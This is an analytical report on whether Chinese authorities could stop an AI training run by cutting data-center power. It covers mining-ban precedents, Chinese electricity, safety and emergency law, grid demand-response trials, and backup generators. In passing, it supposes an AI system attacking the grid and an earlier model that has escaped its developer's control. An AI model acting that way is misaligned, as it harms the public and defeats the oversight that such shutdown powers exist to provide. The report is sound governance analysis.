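| January 2022 | 21.1% | about 40 EH/s | Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance |
| Fourth quarter 2025 | 14.1% | 145 EH/s | TheEnergyMag |
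| First quarter 2026 | 11.7% | 125 EH/s | Philpot |
| Third quarter 2026 | 12.2% | 115 EH/s | Philpot |

The Cambridge and Luxor figures come from different organizations, and both are estimates of mining that people are trying to hide, so small changes mean little. But China's estimated 115 EH/s is large, close to the hash rate of the entire world network in June 2021, after the first closures.

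Machines have become more efficient since then, so electricity use has grown much less. Mining machines from the last six years or so need very roughly 20–35 joules per trillion guesses. On that assumption:

115 million trillion guesses per second × 20–35 joules ≈ 2.3–4.0 GW

This equals the full load of about 9 to 15 campuses the size of VNET's in Ulanqab. Five years after the ban, China probably still has a few gigawatts of computing that its government wants gone. It survives because the sites are small and scattered, and often get their electricity from outside the public grid.

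### How AI data centers differ from the mines

**Number and size of sites.** In 2021, officials knew of 26 mines in Sichuan and had to search for many more. Large AI sites are few and well known. China had built 42 clusters of around 10,000 chips or more by the end of 2025, according to a count 王 gave in 2026. Some mines were also large. Bitmain, which makes mining machines, had a site with 25,000 of them in Ordos, Inner Mongolia, according to China Daily. At 1.5–3 kW each, they would draw about 40–75 MW. But a miner could split such a site into a hundred small ones with little loss, because each machine works independently, whereas splitting a training run would lose the fast network that keeps the chips synchronized. The covert mining that survived the ban is therefore a poor guide to whether anyone could hide a frontier training run in the same way.

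Many miners were small private operators with no other business to protect, and those who stayed after the ban hide their identity. Large AI sites belong to companies such as Huawei, Alibaba and VNET, or to state-owned telecom operators. These owners hold licenses, depend on state banks and in many other ways on officials, and have managers whom officials can call. The government could probably stop most of them with an instruction, so a power cut would matter mainly if a company refused or delayed, or if someone had to be sure that it had obeyed.

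The biggest technical difference between cutting power to a mine and to a large data center is that the data center has backup power. A mine that loses electricity loses only the coins it would have earned in those hours, and mining depends on very cheap electricity, so miners had no reason to keep diesel generators. Cutting the power therefore stopped the computing at once. Ethan Vera, chief operating officer of Luxor, told Philpot that mines can power down instantly, which the AI sites replacing them cannot yet do.

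Miners could follow the rainy season across China because a mining machine needs little more than a socket, a fan and a slow internet connection. AI data centers are harder to move. *The Last Cheap Watt* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) notes that they have contracts with customers who expect them to stay online. Their chips also depend on dense cabling and cooling, and moving a large cluster would mean finding another site with hundreds of megawatts and a grid connection, which can take years. This helps the government in an emergency, because the machines would still be in the same place a week later. Over a longer period, though, a company could rent computing abroad instead of moving its own.

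Mining lacked the political support that AI computing now has. In its 2021 notice, the NDRC described mining as using a lot of energy and contributing little to the economy. Inner Mongolia closed its mines that spring, and in October it published a digital economy plan that promoted computing infrastructure and cloud services. In April 2026 the Politburo, the Communist Party's leading body, called for building a national computing network, according to People's Daily. In June Chongqing's government announced support for clusters of 10,000 or more chips at a joint base in Xinjiang, where officials are still searching for mines.

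Local officials would therefore have much more to lose from shutting down an AI campus than from closing a mine. Even with the mines, Sichuan's planners thought it necessary to tell power companies to carry out the order "without any discount". Patrick Gruhn, head of Perpetuals.com, suggested to Reuters that mining has come back because of local economic incentives. A similar order against AI data centers would almost certainly have to come from the central leadership, and the provinces would have stronger reasons to ask for exceptions.

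## Does Chinese law allow power to be cut for reasons other than a shortage?

Chinese grid companies may cut off a business's power for reasons other than a shortage, such as unpaid bills or electricity theft. Safety regulators can also have a company's power cut if it defies a stop order and there is a danger of an accident. None of these grounds clearly covers a company that obeys every safety and electricity rule but refuses to stop a training run. Emergency law is probably the best legal basis for cutting off such a company, but only if the government treats the run as part of an emergency.

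A rule's rank determines how much it can authorize. Laws passed by the national legislature rank above regulations issued by the State Council, which rank above rules issued by ministries. A ministry can tell grid companies how to use existing legal authority, but it generally cannot create new authority to force a company to do something.

| Rule | Ground for cutting power | Who decides | Notice | Where the user can object |
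|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity Law, Articles 29 and 65 | Maintenance, lawful rationing, illegal use, endangering the supply | Grid company or local power department | Advance notice for interruptions under Article 29 | Local power department |
| Electricity Supply and Use Regulation, Articles 39 and 40 | Overdue bills, serious misuse | Grid company | Set by national procedure | Local power department |
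| Power Supply Business Rules, Articles 69 and 70 | Eight kinds of violation | Grid company | 3–7 days, then 30 minutes | Local power department |
| Same rules, Article 69 | Force majeure, urgent danger, theft | Grid company | None, except a warning in cases of theft | Local power department |
| Power Supply Supervision Measures, Article 24 | Government decision against a phased-out, closed or polluting company | Government department | None set | The body that made the decision, or a court |
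| Work Safety Law, Article 70 | Defying a stop order when an accident is a real danger | Head of the safety regulator | 24 hours, except in emergencies | Administrative review or a court |

### Grounds in electricity law

The legislature last amended the Electricity Law in 2018, according to China Justice Observer's *Electric Power Law of China (2018)* (2018). Article 29 of the amended text, the National People's Congress Standing Committee's *中华人民共和国电力法（2018年修正）* (2018), requires a grid company to supply its users without interruption while the power system is working normally. The article lists maintenance, lawful rationing and illegal use of electricity as reasons for an interruption, and its wording leaves room for others. An official could argue that these include a government stop order. But the listed reasons all concern electricity itself, and Article 26 obliges the company to supply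 the users in its area.

Under Article 65, the local power department can suspend supply to a user that endangers electrical safety or disrupts "the order of supply and use", if the case is serious or the user refuses to correct it. It can also fine the user up to 50,000 yuan. "Order" here refers to the electricity system, so the article gives officials no authority over what a user computes.

The State Council's Electricity Supply and Use Regulation, amended in 2019, allows a grid company to stop supplying a user whose bill is more than 30 days overdue, after demanding payment. It also allows this for serious misuse, which for a data center might mean exceeding its contracted capacity, tampering with the load control device or connecting its generators to the grid without permission.

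The regulation also forbids users from exceeding a planned allocation of electricity, and Article 29 requires local power departments to plan electricity use in line with national industrial policy. In principle, a department could give a data center a very small allocation and treat any use above it as a violation. This would be a strained use of a provision from 1996, and the newer Power Supply Business Rules, in force since June 1, 2024, do not list exceeding an allocation as a violation.

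Article 69 of the Business Rules has the most complete list of grounds. A grid company may stop supplying a user that:

- endangers the supply or disrupts its order
- leaves a bill unpaid for more than 30 days, despite a demand for payment
- fails an inspection of its electrical equipment and does not fix the problem in time
- disturbs the quality of the power on the grid and does not correct this in time
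- refuses to remove capacity it added without permission
- refuses to pay charges for breaking the supply contract
- breaks the rules on safety or orderly power use and refuses to comply
- resells power without permission

In these cases the company must give the user written notice three to seven days before the cut and a reminder 30 minutes before it. If the user is classed as an important power user, the company must also send the notice to the power department. Once the reason for a cut is gone, the company has 24 hours to restore power or explain why it can't.

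The company may cut power immediately in cases of force majeure or urgent danger, or when it has confirmed electricity theft and told the user it will stop the supply. Urgent danger is the most flexible ground in the rules, which do not define it. A grid company could plausibly use it if an AI system were attacking the grid. Cutting power to a model still in training on this ground would be much harder to justify, because the company cannot see what the model is or what it might do.

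The Business Rules give the state more freedom before a site is connected. Under Article 21, a grid company can postpone an application for new or additional capacity if the government restricts that type of project. Officials could therefore keep a data center from expanding without finding that it had violated any rule.

### Closure orders and accident hazards

Some rules let government departments use grid companies to enforce decisions about matters other than electricity. Under Article 24 of the Power Supply Supervision Measures, which the NDRC revised in January 2024, grid companies must carry out lawful government decisions to cut or limit power to companies that the state is phasing out, has closed or has found breaking environmental law. Grid companies also may not reconnect a user under an order to correct a problem until the government tells them to.

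Article 24 covers a wide range of companies, but it gives no department a new power to close them, so the government's decision must already be lawful. If the NDRC put some kind of AI training on its list of industries to eliminate, as it did with cryptocurrency mining, Article 24 would be much easier to use. Until then, the government would need another law that allows it to close the operator.

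The clearest power to cut a business's electricity is in the Work Safety Law, which the legislature last amended in 2021. If inspectors find a major accident hazard and can't ensure safety while the company removes it, Article 65 lets them order the company to stop production or stop using the equipment. Article 70 then allows a power cut if all of these conditions hold:

1. The regulator has lawfully ordered the company to stop because of a major accident hazard.
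2. The company refuses.
3. There is a real danger of an accident.
4. Cutting the power is itself safe.
5. The head of the regulator approves.

The regulator notifies the grid company in writing, and the grid company must cooperate. The user gets 24 hours' notice unless there is an emergency that threatens safety. Once the user has complied and removed the hazard, the regulator must promptly end the cut. A user that keeps defying the order also risks closure, the loss of its licenses and a five-year ban on its head running any business.

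Local regulators include power cuts in their enforcement procedures. The emergency management bureau of Tumxuk, a city in Xinjiang, lists a request that suppliers cut off a company's electricity as one of its means of enforcement, along with extra fines and auctions of seized property.

An AI data center could easily fall under this law for ordinary reasons, such as a fire risk in its battery rooms. The law would be harder to apply to a dangerous model, because it covers accidents in production and its examples are mines, metal smelting, construction and hazardous materials. However, Article 10 lets local governments choose a regulator for a new industry that has none, and Article 118 requires ministries to define major accident hazards in their fields. The government could use these provisions to prepare rules for AI in advance, but an operator could still argue that harm caused by a model's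 abilities is not a production accident.

### Limits on forcing a company to comply

The *Administrative Coercion Law of the People's Republic of China* (2011), passed by the National People's Congress Standing Committee, limits how officials can force people and companies to obey. Article 43 forbids officials to cut off households' water, electricity, heating or gas to make someone comply with a decision. The ban does not cover businesses, so a data center can't rely on it.

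But officials still need legal authority to cut power where no law forbids it. Under Article 13, only a law passed by the legislature can give a government body the power to enforce its own decisions. The Work Safety Law gives safety regulators this power. A department without it has to ask a court to enforce its decision, and officials who use coercion without a legal basis face discipline from their superiors.

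The court route is slow enough that a training run could finish before the court rules. The department must wait until the operator's time to challenge the order has run out. It then sends a written demand and waits ten working days before applying to the court, which has five working days to accept the case and seven more to rule. The steps from the demand onward can take 22 working days, or more than four weeks, and the court can take up to 30 days to rule if the order looks clearly unlawful.

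Article 59 lets the department ask the court for immediate enforcement in urgent cases involving public safety. If the court's president approves, the court must act within five working days of its ruling.

Departments that can enforce their own decisions must normally send a written demand, hear the company's defense and issue a written decision before they act. The company can ask for administrative review (a review within the government) or sue, and can claim compensation if the enforcement was unlawful. Enforcement must pause if it could cause losses that are hard to repair and a pause would not harm the public interest. The operator of an expensive training run would almost certainly ask for a pause on these grounds, and the department would reply that it issued the order to protect the public interest.

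Sealing the server hall would stop the computing more directly than cutting the power. But a law or regulation must also authorize the department to do this, the premises must be connected to a violation, and the seal can normally last no more than 60 days.

### Emergency law and AI incidents

These procedures matter much less in an emergency, because Article 3 of the Administrative Coercion Law leaves emergency measures to other laws and State Council regulations. The most important of these is the Emergency Response Law, which the legislature revised in June 2024, effective November 1, according to *Emergency Response Law (Revision)* (Wei 2024).

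Article 2 of the revised Emergency Response Law defines an emergency as an event that happens suddenly, causes or may cause serious harm to society, and calls for emergency measures. The definition covers natural disasters, accidents, public health events and public security incidents such as riots or terrorist attacks. AI is not a separate category. An AI system that was disabling hospitals or payment systems could probably count as an accident or a public security incident. A training run is harder to fit into the definition, because it is planned and gradual and any harm would come later. Officials would have a stronger case for treating one as an emergency if, for example, an earlier version of the model had already escaped the developer's control.

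Article 50 of the 2007 version of the law let a government dealing with a public security incident control the supply of electricity, fuel, gas and water in a particular area. In an accident, Article 49 let it suspend business activities that could make the harm worse. Legislators probably kept both powers in the 2024 version. If so, these powers are the strongest legal basis for cutting off a data center that has broken no rule, as long as the government can show there is an emergency.

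The 2025 national emergency plan also covers AI. It can determine which departments respond to an AI incident and how they work together, but because it is neither a law nor a State Council regulation, it can't by itself give them the power to cut off a company.

The Cybersecurity Law could create a power to cut electricity for reasons other than a shortage, since the legislature passed it. Its 2016 text lets the State Council approve temporary limits on network communications in a particular area during a major public security incident. Those limits would cut a data center's connection to the outside world, but training could continue inside. Amendments in force since January 2026 added an article on AI, which commits the state in general terms to support research, monitor risks and strengthen safety supervision.

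The electricity, work safety and coercion rules do not mention AI. It is unclear whether any more specialized rule adopted by late 2026 names a power cut as a remedy for an AI incident.

### An operator that has broken no rule

Suppose a central government department orders a private company in Ulanqab to stop a training run because of what the model may be able to do, and the company refuses. The company has paid its electricity bills, stayed within its contracted capacity and passed its energy-saving review.

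| Possible ground | Would it work? |
|---|---|
| Violation of electricity rules | No, because the company has complied with them |
| Urgent danger under the Business Rules | Doubtful, unless the model is already causing harm |
| Work Safety Law | Doubtful, unless officials have defined such models as an accident hazard |
| Government closure decision | Only if another law allows the closure |
| Court enforcement | Possible if the stop order is lawful, but probably slow |
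| Emergency Response Law | Probably, if there is a sudden event that counts as an emergency |

Most of these routes also require the stop order itself to be lawful. Cutting power can enforce an order but does not give it a legal basis.

Officials who wanted a safer legal ground for a cut would probably look for an ordinary violation. A large site must comply with fire safety rules, energy limits and equipment inspections, and it may have used more energy than its approval allows. An order to correct one of these problems could lead to a lawful cut, and the grid company could not then reconnect the site without the government's permission. But finding a violation takes time, and the data center's operator could end the cut by correcting the violation, without agreeing to stop the training run.

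### What an instruction to the grid company achieves

A dispatch center can switch off a line even if the order lacks a good legal basis. Grid company managers risk more by refusing the government than by cutting off a customer. If a company fails to carry out a lawful decision under Article 24 of the Supervision Measures, the regulator can warn it and, in serious cases, seek discipline for the people responsible. The Electricity Law has similar penalties for an unjustified cut, but the local power department enforces them, and it is unlikely to punish a grid company for obeying the local government.

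Sichuan's 2021 order to cut off cryptocurrency mines took effect within days, three months before the national ban on new mining projects.

The Business Rules also give the grid company some protection. Under Article 96, when a change in national law or policy affects the main terms of a supply contract, both sides must follow the new law or policy. A central government decision to halt certain training runs could count as such a change, even without new legislation. The article refers to national policy, so an instruction from a city or province would be a weaker defense.

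The operator could object in several ways, but probably not in time to save the run. It could complain to the local power department or to the NEA's regional office, which answers to the central government. It could also sue the department that gave the instruction, or claim damages from the grid company for breach of contract. None of the electricity rules requires the company to restore power while a complaint is pending. If officials gave the instruction by telephone, the operator might struggle to prove who made the decision.

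The Electricity Law's ban on unlawful interference in dispatch applies to officials as well as users. A grid manager could cite it to ask for a written order or to check with headquarters before cutting power. This would be most likely if the instruction came from a local official and the data center belonged to a company with influence in Beijing. A manager would have little reason to delay if the central leadership gave a clear order.

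The lack of a clear legal basis would probably be a bigger obstacle to keeping the power off than to cutting it. Safety cuts must end when the company complies and removes the hazard, and emergency powers are meant for a particular event. A halt lasting months would give the operator time to appeal, find political support and argue that the original reason no longer applied.

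## How far do data centers already cut their load when the grid asks?

Chinese data centers cut their load when a grid company asks, but so far only in small amounts and by agreement. In the summer of 2026, State Grid subsidiaries got data centers to cut about 100 MW in Shanghai and about 100 MW in northern Hebei, where the cut took about ten minutes. Some of the Shanghai data centers started diesel generators, so computing fell by less than the load on the grid.

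### Compute-power coordination

The trials are part of compute-power coordination (算电协同), the policy of planning and running data centers and the power system together. The policy steers companies toward wind and solar power when they choose where to build. In daily operation, data centers are supposed to step up energy-intensive training when renewable power is abundant and scale back when the grid is under strain (Li 2026, *Shanghai’s computing-grid coordination marks a national first*).

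The idea entered national policy in 2023 in a document on carrying out "East Data, West Computing", according to Xinhua. In 2024 the National Data Bureau, which oversees data and computing policy, started pilots in several computing hubs and in Qinghai and Xinjiang, 中国青年报 (China Youth Daily) reports. In March 2026 the Government Work Report, the premier's annual statement of goals to the national legislature, listed it as an infrastructure project alongside very large AI computing clusters. The government also wrote it into the five-year plan for 2026–2030.

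China has more wind and solar capacity than it can always use, and the government appears to want computing to absorb the surplus, according to Carnegie China's *Are Data Centers the Solution to China’s Renewables Excess Capacity?* (2026). Officials therefore have at least as much interest in getting data centers to use more power when it is sunny or windy as in getting them to use less at the evening peak.

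The *Action Plan for Promoting Two-Way Empowerment Between Artificial Intelligence and Energy* (2026) has 29 tasks, and one goal for 2027 is a marked improvement in how well computing facilities and clean energy respond to each other, according to China Energy News. The NDRC and the NEA issued the plan together with the National Data Bureau and the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. It is dated April 8, and the agencies made it public on May 8.

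The four agencies make several requests of data centers as adjustable load:

- They encourage data centers to take part in running the grid as a flexible resource.
- They want electricity prices to guide how operators manage their energy use and when they move computing between regions.
- They support data centers' entry into the markets for electricity, demand response and ancillary services, which are services that keep the grid stable.
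- They encourage operators to install batteries that help hold the grid's voltage and frequency steady, and to replace diesel generators with cleaner backup power.

None of these provisions requires a data center to cut its load. The power to compel cuts still comes from the Load Management Measures, which treat a data center like any other large user.

Liu Mingyang, a deputy director of the NEA's power department, said in May that coordination between data centers and the grid was at an initial stage. Experts at an industry forum that month agreed, according to Caixin's *China’s AI Boom Puts New Strains on the Grid, Experts Say* (2026). The grid does not yet depend on this coordination. On July 10 the national load reached a record 1,518 GW, and Liu's colleague Tan Hongjiang told the state broadcaster CCTV that most of the summer's growth came from air conditioning, with data centers still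 a small part. The 2026 trials were mainly preparation for later years, although northern Hebei was already short of capacity.

### The Shanghai trial

State Grid's Shanghai company ran the most complete trial in July 2026. It asked 16 data centers to cut their load at the same time, and their combined load fell by as much as 97.8 MW within two hours, according to 王 and 李 (2026). The sites belonged to companies including China Telecom, GDS, Alibaba and the state-owned electronics group INESA. Li counts 16 operators, but 16 sites is more likely because the city's coordination group had only 15 companies.

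The grid company used three methods, which had never before been combined in one trial in China.

Operators lowered their power use by adjusting on-site equipment, including air conditioning, batteries, servers and tanks of chilled water. The tanks let an operator cool water in advance and switch off its chillers at the peak. Servers draw less power if the operator postpones tasks that nobody is waiting for or limits the chips' power, which slows them down.

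Some data centers switched part or all of their supply to diesel generators. A site can disconnect from the grid completely, or run its generators alongside the grid connection for a few hours.

**Moving tasks.** Operators sent computing tasks to data centers in other regions.

| Method | Times used | Load on Shanghai's grid | Computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowering power use | 13 | Falls | Falls only if the servers draw less |
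| Switching to diesel | 3 | Falls by up to the site's whole load | Continues as before |
| Moving tasks | 1 | Falls | Continues elsewhere, where the load rises |

Only the first method can reduce the total amount of computing, and only when operators apply it to the servers. Operators can also cut the load on the grid by adjusting cooling or using batteries, without slowing any chips. Postponed tasks usually run later the same day.

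The three methods were used 17 times in total, but how many megawatts each contributed is unknown. Three sites on diesel could easily have contributed more than several sites adjusting their air conditioning, because generators can carry a site's entire load. The servers' share of the 97.8 MW is therefore also unknown and may have been small.

The task transfer is better documented because the grid company also tested it separately with a China Telecom computing center in Lingang, a district of Shanghai. Over three days, the center moved work between Shanghai, Anhui and Xinjiang according to local electricity prices. It handled about 280,000 requests from users of finished models and produced 33 million tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. Electricity for the computing cost about 31% less. The test was small, since Chinese models were handling more than 140 trillion tokens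 a day by March 2026, according to Xinhua, roughly four million times as many as the test produced in total. It showed that the method works for short, independent requests, but it did not include moving a training run.

The 97.8 MW that data centers cut in the trial was only about 0.2% of Shanghai's 2025 peak load, which the city's economy and informatization commission put at 42.16 GW. It was still more than the 73 MW that the 2021 winter plan expected from all the city's large information service users. The trial used about 60% of the 162.1 MW of adjustable load that data centers have registered with the city's virtual power plant, a control platform that lets the grid company call on many scattered users as if they were one power station. Since 2025, the city's rationing plan has given such platforms priority over other measures during short shortages.

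### How many chips is 97.8 MW?

Li compares the reduction to switching off almost 140,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, a common processor for AI training that uses up to 700 watts:

97.8 MW ÷ 700 W ≈ 140,000 chips

This counts only the chips. An H100 usually sits in a server with seven others, and the server also has ordinary processors, memory, network cards and fans. Such a server draws up to 10.2 kW, or 1,275 W per chip. The building needs power for cooling as well. At a PUE of 1.2, the sum is:

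97.8 MW ÷ 1.2 = 81.5 MW for computing equipment

81.5 MW ÷ 10.2 kW ≈ 8,000 servers ≈ 64,000 chips

The more realistic figure is less than half of Li's. It is a maximum, reached only if the whole reduction came from switching off AI servers and their cooling. If half had come from diesel, batteries and chilled water, the figure would be about 32,000. Many of the 16 sites probably run ordinary cloud servers, so the comparison only gives a sense of scale.

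The energy saved depends as much on how long the cut lasts as on how many chips it covers. A cut of 97.8 MW held for the full two hours would save 196 MWh, which China's data centers together use in about 36 seconds.

### Northern Hebei and Wuhan

The northern Hebei trial took place during a real strain on the grid, as demand there set several records in August 2026. During one evening peak, State Grid told data centers in the area that power was tight and invited them to help. China Youth Daily reports that 11 of them freed more than 100 MW in less than ten minutes. Ding Cong, an engineer at a telecom design institute in Shanghai, told Yicai Global that it was the first time data centers in China had adjusted their load on this scale in response to the grid.

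The 11 sites' ten-minute response was fast even compared with the compulsory system in Shanghai's 2021 plan, under which the first round of remote load control would take effect after 30 minutes. This suggests that the sites had equipment ready and staff who could act on a message at once. Neither China Youth Daily nor Ding described what the operators did, but batteries, generators and cooling can all respond within minutes, so the sites may have cut their load without losing any computing.

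The 11 sites were also a small part of the region's industry. State Grid's subsidiary monitors 117 computing centers there. Data companies in Zhangjiakou, one of the region's cities, used 9.54 TWh in 2025, according to Beijing Daily, or about 1.1 GW on average. The 100 MW was less than a tenth of that. One operator in Zhangjiakou, Heying Data, has 700 MW of IT capacity in service.

In September, two data centers in Wuhan connected 15 MW of flexible load to Hubei province's virtual power plant. Yicai Global describes this as central China's first market transaction of its kind. The 15 MW is the amount the sites made available, and their actual load cuts may have been different.

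| | Shanghai | Northern Hebei | Wuhan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | July 2026 | August 2026 | September 2026 |
| Data centers | 16 | 11 | 2 |
| Size | 97.8 MW | Over 100 MW | 15 MW made available |
| Time | Within two hours | Under 10 minutes | Not reported |
| Occasion | Planned test | Evening peak with record demand | Market transaction |

The three total about 213 MW, which is about 1% of the average load of all data centers in China and less than VNET's Ulanqab campus would draw at full load.

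Other provinces have concentrated on moving work to cheaper hours or places. On July 22, State Grid's Qinghai company and two supercomputing centers, in Qinghai and the eastern city of Wuxi, moved tasks between provinces in response to electricity price differences, according to Sxcoal's *Qinghai power grid completes cross-province computing dispatch test*. In October the city of Yangzhou opened a platform that schedules postponable tasks for hours with plenty of cheap renewable power. Electricity prices in Shandong and Sichuan sometimes fall below zero on sunny or windy afternoons, which gives operators a good reason to shift work that can wait.

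### All the participants had agreed

Every data center in these trials agreed to take part. The Shanghai sites had to prepare in advance, because chilled-water tanks help at the peak only if they have already been cooled. In northern Hebei the grid company sent an invitation, which sites could ignore without breaking any rule. If the company invited all 117 centers, fewer than one in ten joined.

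Companies that volunteer may still be under pressure. Shanghai's economy and informatization commission organized the city's group of 15 companies, which includes Tencent, Alibaba, GDS and Baosight. The same commission inspects data centers' energy use and chose which companies could build in 2021. A company that expects to need its approval again has a good reason to agree. This influence could help officials slow computing without a formal order, but none of the trials tested whether it would work on a company that stood to lose something important.

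### What the grid company can see

A grid company measures a data center's load at the meter. It cannot see the computing inside, according to Wang Zesen of State Grid's northern Hebei subsidiary. His company has built a platform that estimates computing activity from electricity data and tracks the load curves of the 117 centers, Hebei Daily reported on December 1, 2026. It is State Grid's first such system.

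Load curves can hint at training, but they show only the power drawn from the grid. A curve falls by the same amount whether the operator starts generators or switches off servers. Grid meter readings are therefore enough to pay a data center for demand response, but not to verify that its computers have stopped. To verify that, officials would need readings from the generators and batteries, power data from the servers, or an inspector in the building.

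Operators have commercial reasons to keep such data to themselves. Xinhua's digital business, which launched its own platform for scheduling computing by electricity price in September 2026, promises companies joint modeling in which their data is "usable but not visible". This may be enough to plan load reductions, but it would do little to help an official find out what a particular cluster was training.

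The lack of information also makes an ordinary request hard to carry out. Meng Yao, a researcher at Tsinghua University, gave China Energy News the example of a grid company that wants a data center to shed 50 MW within half an hour. The operator has to decide which tasks to stop. Grid engineers care about the size and precision of the reduction, while computing schedulers care about service quality and the effect on customers. There is no agreed way to translate between these two sets of requirements.

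On the same assumptions as before, 50 MW powers about 33,000 H100 chips. If those chips are working on thousands of separate tasks, the operator can postpone the least urgent. But if they are all being used for one training run, they have to work in step, so the operator would have to pause the whole run, slow down every chip, or start the generators.

State Grid researchers are still proposing the standards that might settle such questions. *算电协同标准体系规划研究* (何, 陈, 江 and colleagues, 2026) proposes seven groups of standards, which cover market transactions and inspection among other subjects. Shanghai is drafting rules for calling on diesel generators and for moving tasks. After visiting companies in the industry, China Securities Journal listed missing market rules and poor coordination between computing and power planning among the obstacles to routine use.

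### Why operators hold back

Yicai Global cautions that being able to adjust load does not entitle an operator to interrupt computing whenever it likes. Companies that rent out server space or cloud computing normally promise their customers continuous service, and in many buildings the customers own the servers. An operator such as GDS or VNET can adjust the cooling and start the generators by itself but generally needs its customers' consent to slow their machines, which favors methods that don't affect computing.

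Grid companies have also built their networks around the promise of uninterrupted power. In Shaoguan, a data center hub in Guangdong, the local grid company has spent 1.7 billion yuan on a system with two substations and two physically separate lines, because computing centers need power without any interruption, according to 王, 许 and 刘 (2026).

Cost is another reason. Each H100 accounts for about 1.5 kW of a site's load in the calculation above, so at the 0.65 yuan per kWh that GDS paid in 2021, an hour's electricity for one chip costs about 1 yuan. That is almost certainly a small part of what a customer pays to rent the chip, so even a large saving on electricity would rarely justify leaving it idle.

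Pei Shanpeng, a director at State Power Investment Corp, made the same point at a conference in Beijing in June 2026. He said AI data centers "cannot really adjust power consumption load much" because operators want to use their expensive chips as quickly and intensively as possible. The Greek newspaper To Vima (2026) published his remarks, apparently from a Reuters report, since The Next Web (2026) credits Reuters for the same story.

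Pei's employer generates power and does not run the grid. In the same report, grid companies object to lines that connect data centers directly to wind and solar farms, because those lines would reduce the sales that pay for their networks. This objection has nothing to do with whether data centers can cut their load.

State Grid's experts are more hopeful than Pei, but their optimism is conditional. The researcher from northern Hebei told the conference that if 15% of the load could be adjusted, the pressure to expand the grid would ease considerably over the next three to five years. For all of China's data centers, 15% of the average load would be 2.9 GW, about 14 times the three trials combined. Sun Shumin, a chief expert at State Grid, told China Energy News that computing would be an excellent resource for the grid if its load were predictable and operators could shift and control it.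 He thinks the dispatch systems are technically ready but the market arrangements are not.

Pei made his remarks before the trials, which showed that data centers can shed some load quickly. The trials did not refute his main point, because none of the published results separates the reductions that came from idling chips from those that came from running generators.

Data center operators were reluctant to adjust their load for the grid even before the AI boom. For *Data centre flexibility in Germany and China*, Simou and Bolintineanu (2022) interviewed industry experts in both countries and found that many operators saw services to the grid as outside their core business, and in some cases as a risk to it. They also cite an estimate by the research firm BloombergNEF that German data centers could in theory offer 3,800 MW of flexible capacity in 2030. The firm expected only 660 MW, or 17%,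 because so few operators would be willing to take part. Shanghai hopes to increase participation by counting data centers as part of the grid's reserves and paying them for being available.

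## What would a power cut do to an AI training run?

If a dispatch center switched off the line to a large AI site, batteries would probably keep the computers running for several minutes while diesel generators started. Training would stop only if the site had no generators, or if they failed or ran out of fuel. The operator would then have to repeat the work done since the last checkpoint (a saved copy of the run's state), usually a few hours' worth at most.

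### The first fifteen minutes

The table shows what would happen during an unannounced cut at a hypothetical site with a total load of 100 MW and full backup power. At a PUE of 1.2, about 83 MW of that load goes to the computing equipment.

| Time after the cut | What happens | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Batteries take over the servers | Anything without batteries stops |
| Seconds | Pumps keep cooling the chips on battery power | Without pumps, liquid-cooled chips overheat |
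| About a minute | Diesel generators start and take over the load | Some fail to start, or the load is too unsteady for them |
| 7–15 minutes | Batteries run out | The site goes dark if the generators have not taken over |
| Around 12 hours | Stored diesel runs out | The site goes dark unless tankers have arrived |

The batteries belong to an uninterruptible power supply (UPS), which takes over so quickly that the servers keep running. Supplying 83 MW for fifteen minutes takes about 21 MWh of stored energy.

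If a power cut stops the cooling, liquid-cooled chips overheat sooner than air-cooled ones. An air-cooled hall holds a large volume of cold air, which delays overheating. The liquid inside a liquid-cooled chip can absorb almost no extra heat, so if the pumps stop, the chips heat up and shut down almost at once, according to *智算中心基础设施演进白皮书*, a white paper from Vertiv, which makes power and cooling equipment. Vertiv therefore treats battery power for the pumps as essential. Denser racks need liquid cooling, so the problem grows with each generation of hardware. Huawei's *AIDC机房参考设计白皮书*, a reference design for AI data centers, forecasts that an AI rack's power will rise from about 50 kW in 2025 to more than 300 kW in 2028.

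Generators have particular trouble powering training runs because the chips work in step, so the whole site's load drops each time they pause to exchange results. Running finished models does not produce the same pattern, according to Uptime Institute's *Handling AI power fluctuations at the root cause* (2026). A large grid can absorb much of this variation, but a few dozen generators cannot. Vertiv reports that in tests at a large AI center outside China, the generators' voltage and frequency swung visibly once they took over the load. Lithium batteries can smooth the swings if the operator has installed enough of them and the right controls. Otherwise, the operator may have to slow the chips or pause the run, even with plenty of diesel.

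### What the standards require

The national rules are in the Ministry of Housing and Urban-Rural Development's *Code for Design of Data Centers* (2017), known as GB 50174, which sorts data centers into three grades by how much harm an interruption would cause. *智算中心设计规范* (2025), a voluntary standard from Guangdong's cloud computing association, adapts the code to AI data centers.

| Grade | Harm from an interruption | Power system | Minimum battery time in the Guangdong standard |
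|---|---|---|---|
| A | Vital economic loss or serious public disorder | Keeps running after any single accident | 15 minutes |
| B | Considerable economic loss or public disorder | Has spares for equipment that fails | 7 minutes |
| C | Less than either | Needs no spares | None given |

At grade A, the backup supply must be able to carry the site's maximum design load. The Guangdong standard prefers diesel generators but also accepts a dedicated grid line that is independent of the main one. A site with a second line instead of generators would be well protected against a broken cable, but if a dispatcher switched off both lines, it would stop once its batteries ran out.

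Under the national code, the usual fuel reserve for a grade A data center is 12 hours. The Guangdong standard refers to the code and adds that where deliveries are assured, the reserve should last longer than a delivery takes. An operator with a reliable supplier nearby can therefore justify keeping much less than 12 hours of fuel.

### Do AI training sites have this much backup?

Some data centers probably have less backup power. Beijing's draft *人工智能算力中心建设规范* (2025), a construction standard for AI computing centers, requires their power supply to meet GB 50174, but a grade C site also meets that standard. The Guangdong standard lets operators leave out backup for any load that does not need continuous power.

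Vertiv classes AI training as interruptible and concludes that not all of an AI center's load needs batteries and diesel. It advises operators to weigh the cost of backup against the risk that an outage damages expensive servers, and suggests that landlords offer tenants several levels of protection at different prices. Vertiv sells uninterruptible power supplies, so it has no commercial reason to understate the need for them.

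Other evidence points toward full backup. Huawei's reference design includes diesel generators as a standard module, to be built before the customer chooses its chips. According to the manufacturer Cummins (2025), the Agricultural Bank of China ordered 74 of the company's high-voltage diesel generators for the first phase of a data center in Horinger, where Huawei has its own AI campus. At roughly 2 MW each, they could supply about 150 MW. But a bank cannot tolerate an interruption to its payments, so its order is weak evidence of how much backup a data hall used only for training models would have.

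Backup power probably varies between data centers. Companies such as GDS and VNET, which rent space to many customers, need generators to meet their contracts. A developer that builds a campus mainly for its own training has good reason to protect the storage, network and cooling but leave many of the chips without backup power. It is unclear which approach the large campuses in Ulanqab have taken, and the effect of a line cut there depends on this more than on any other technical detail.

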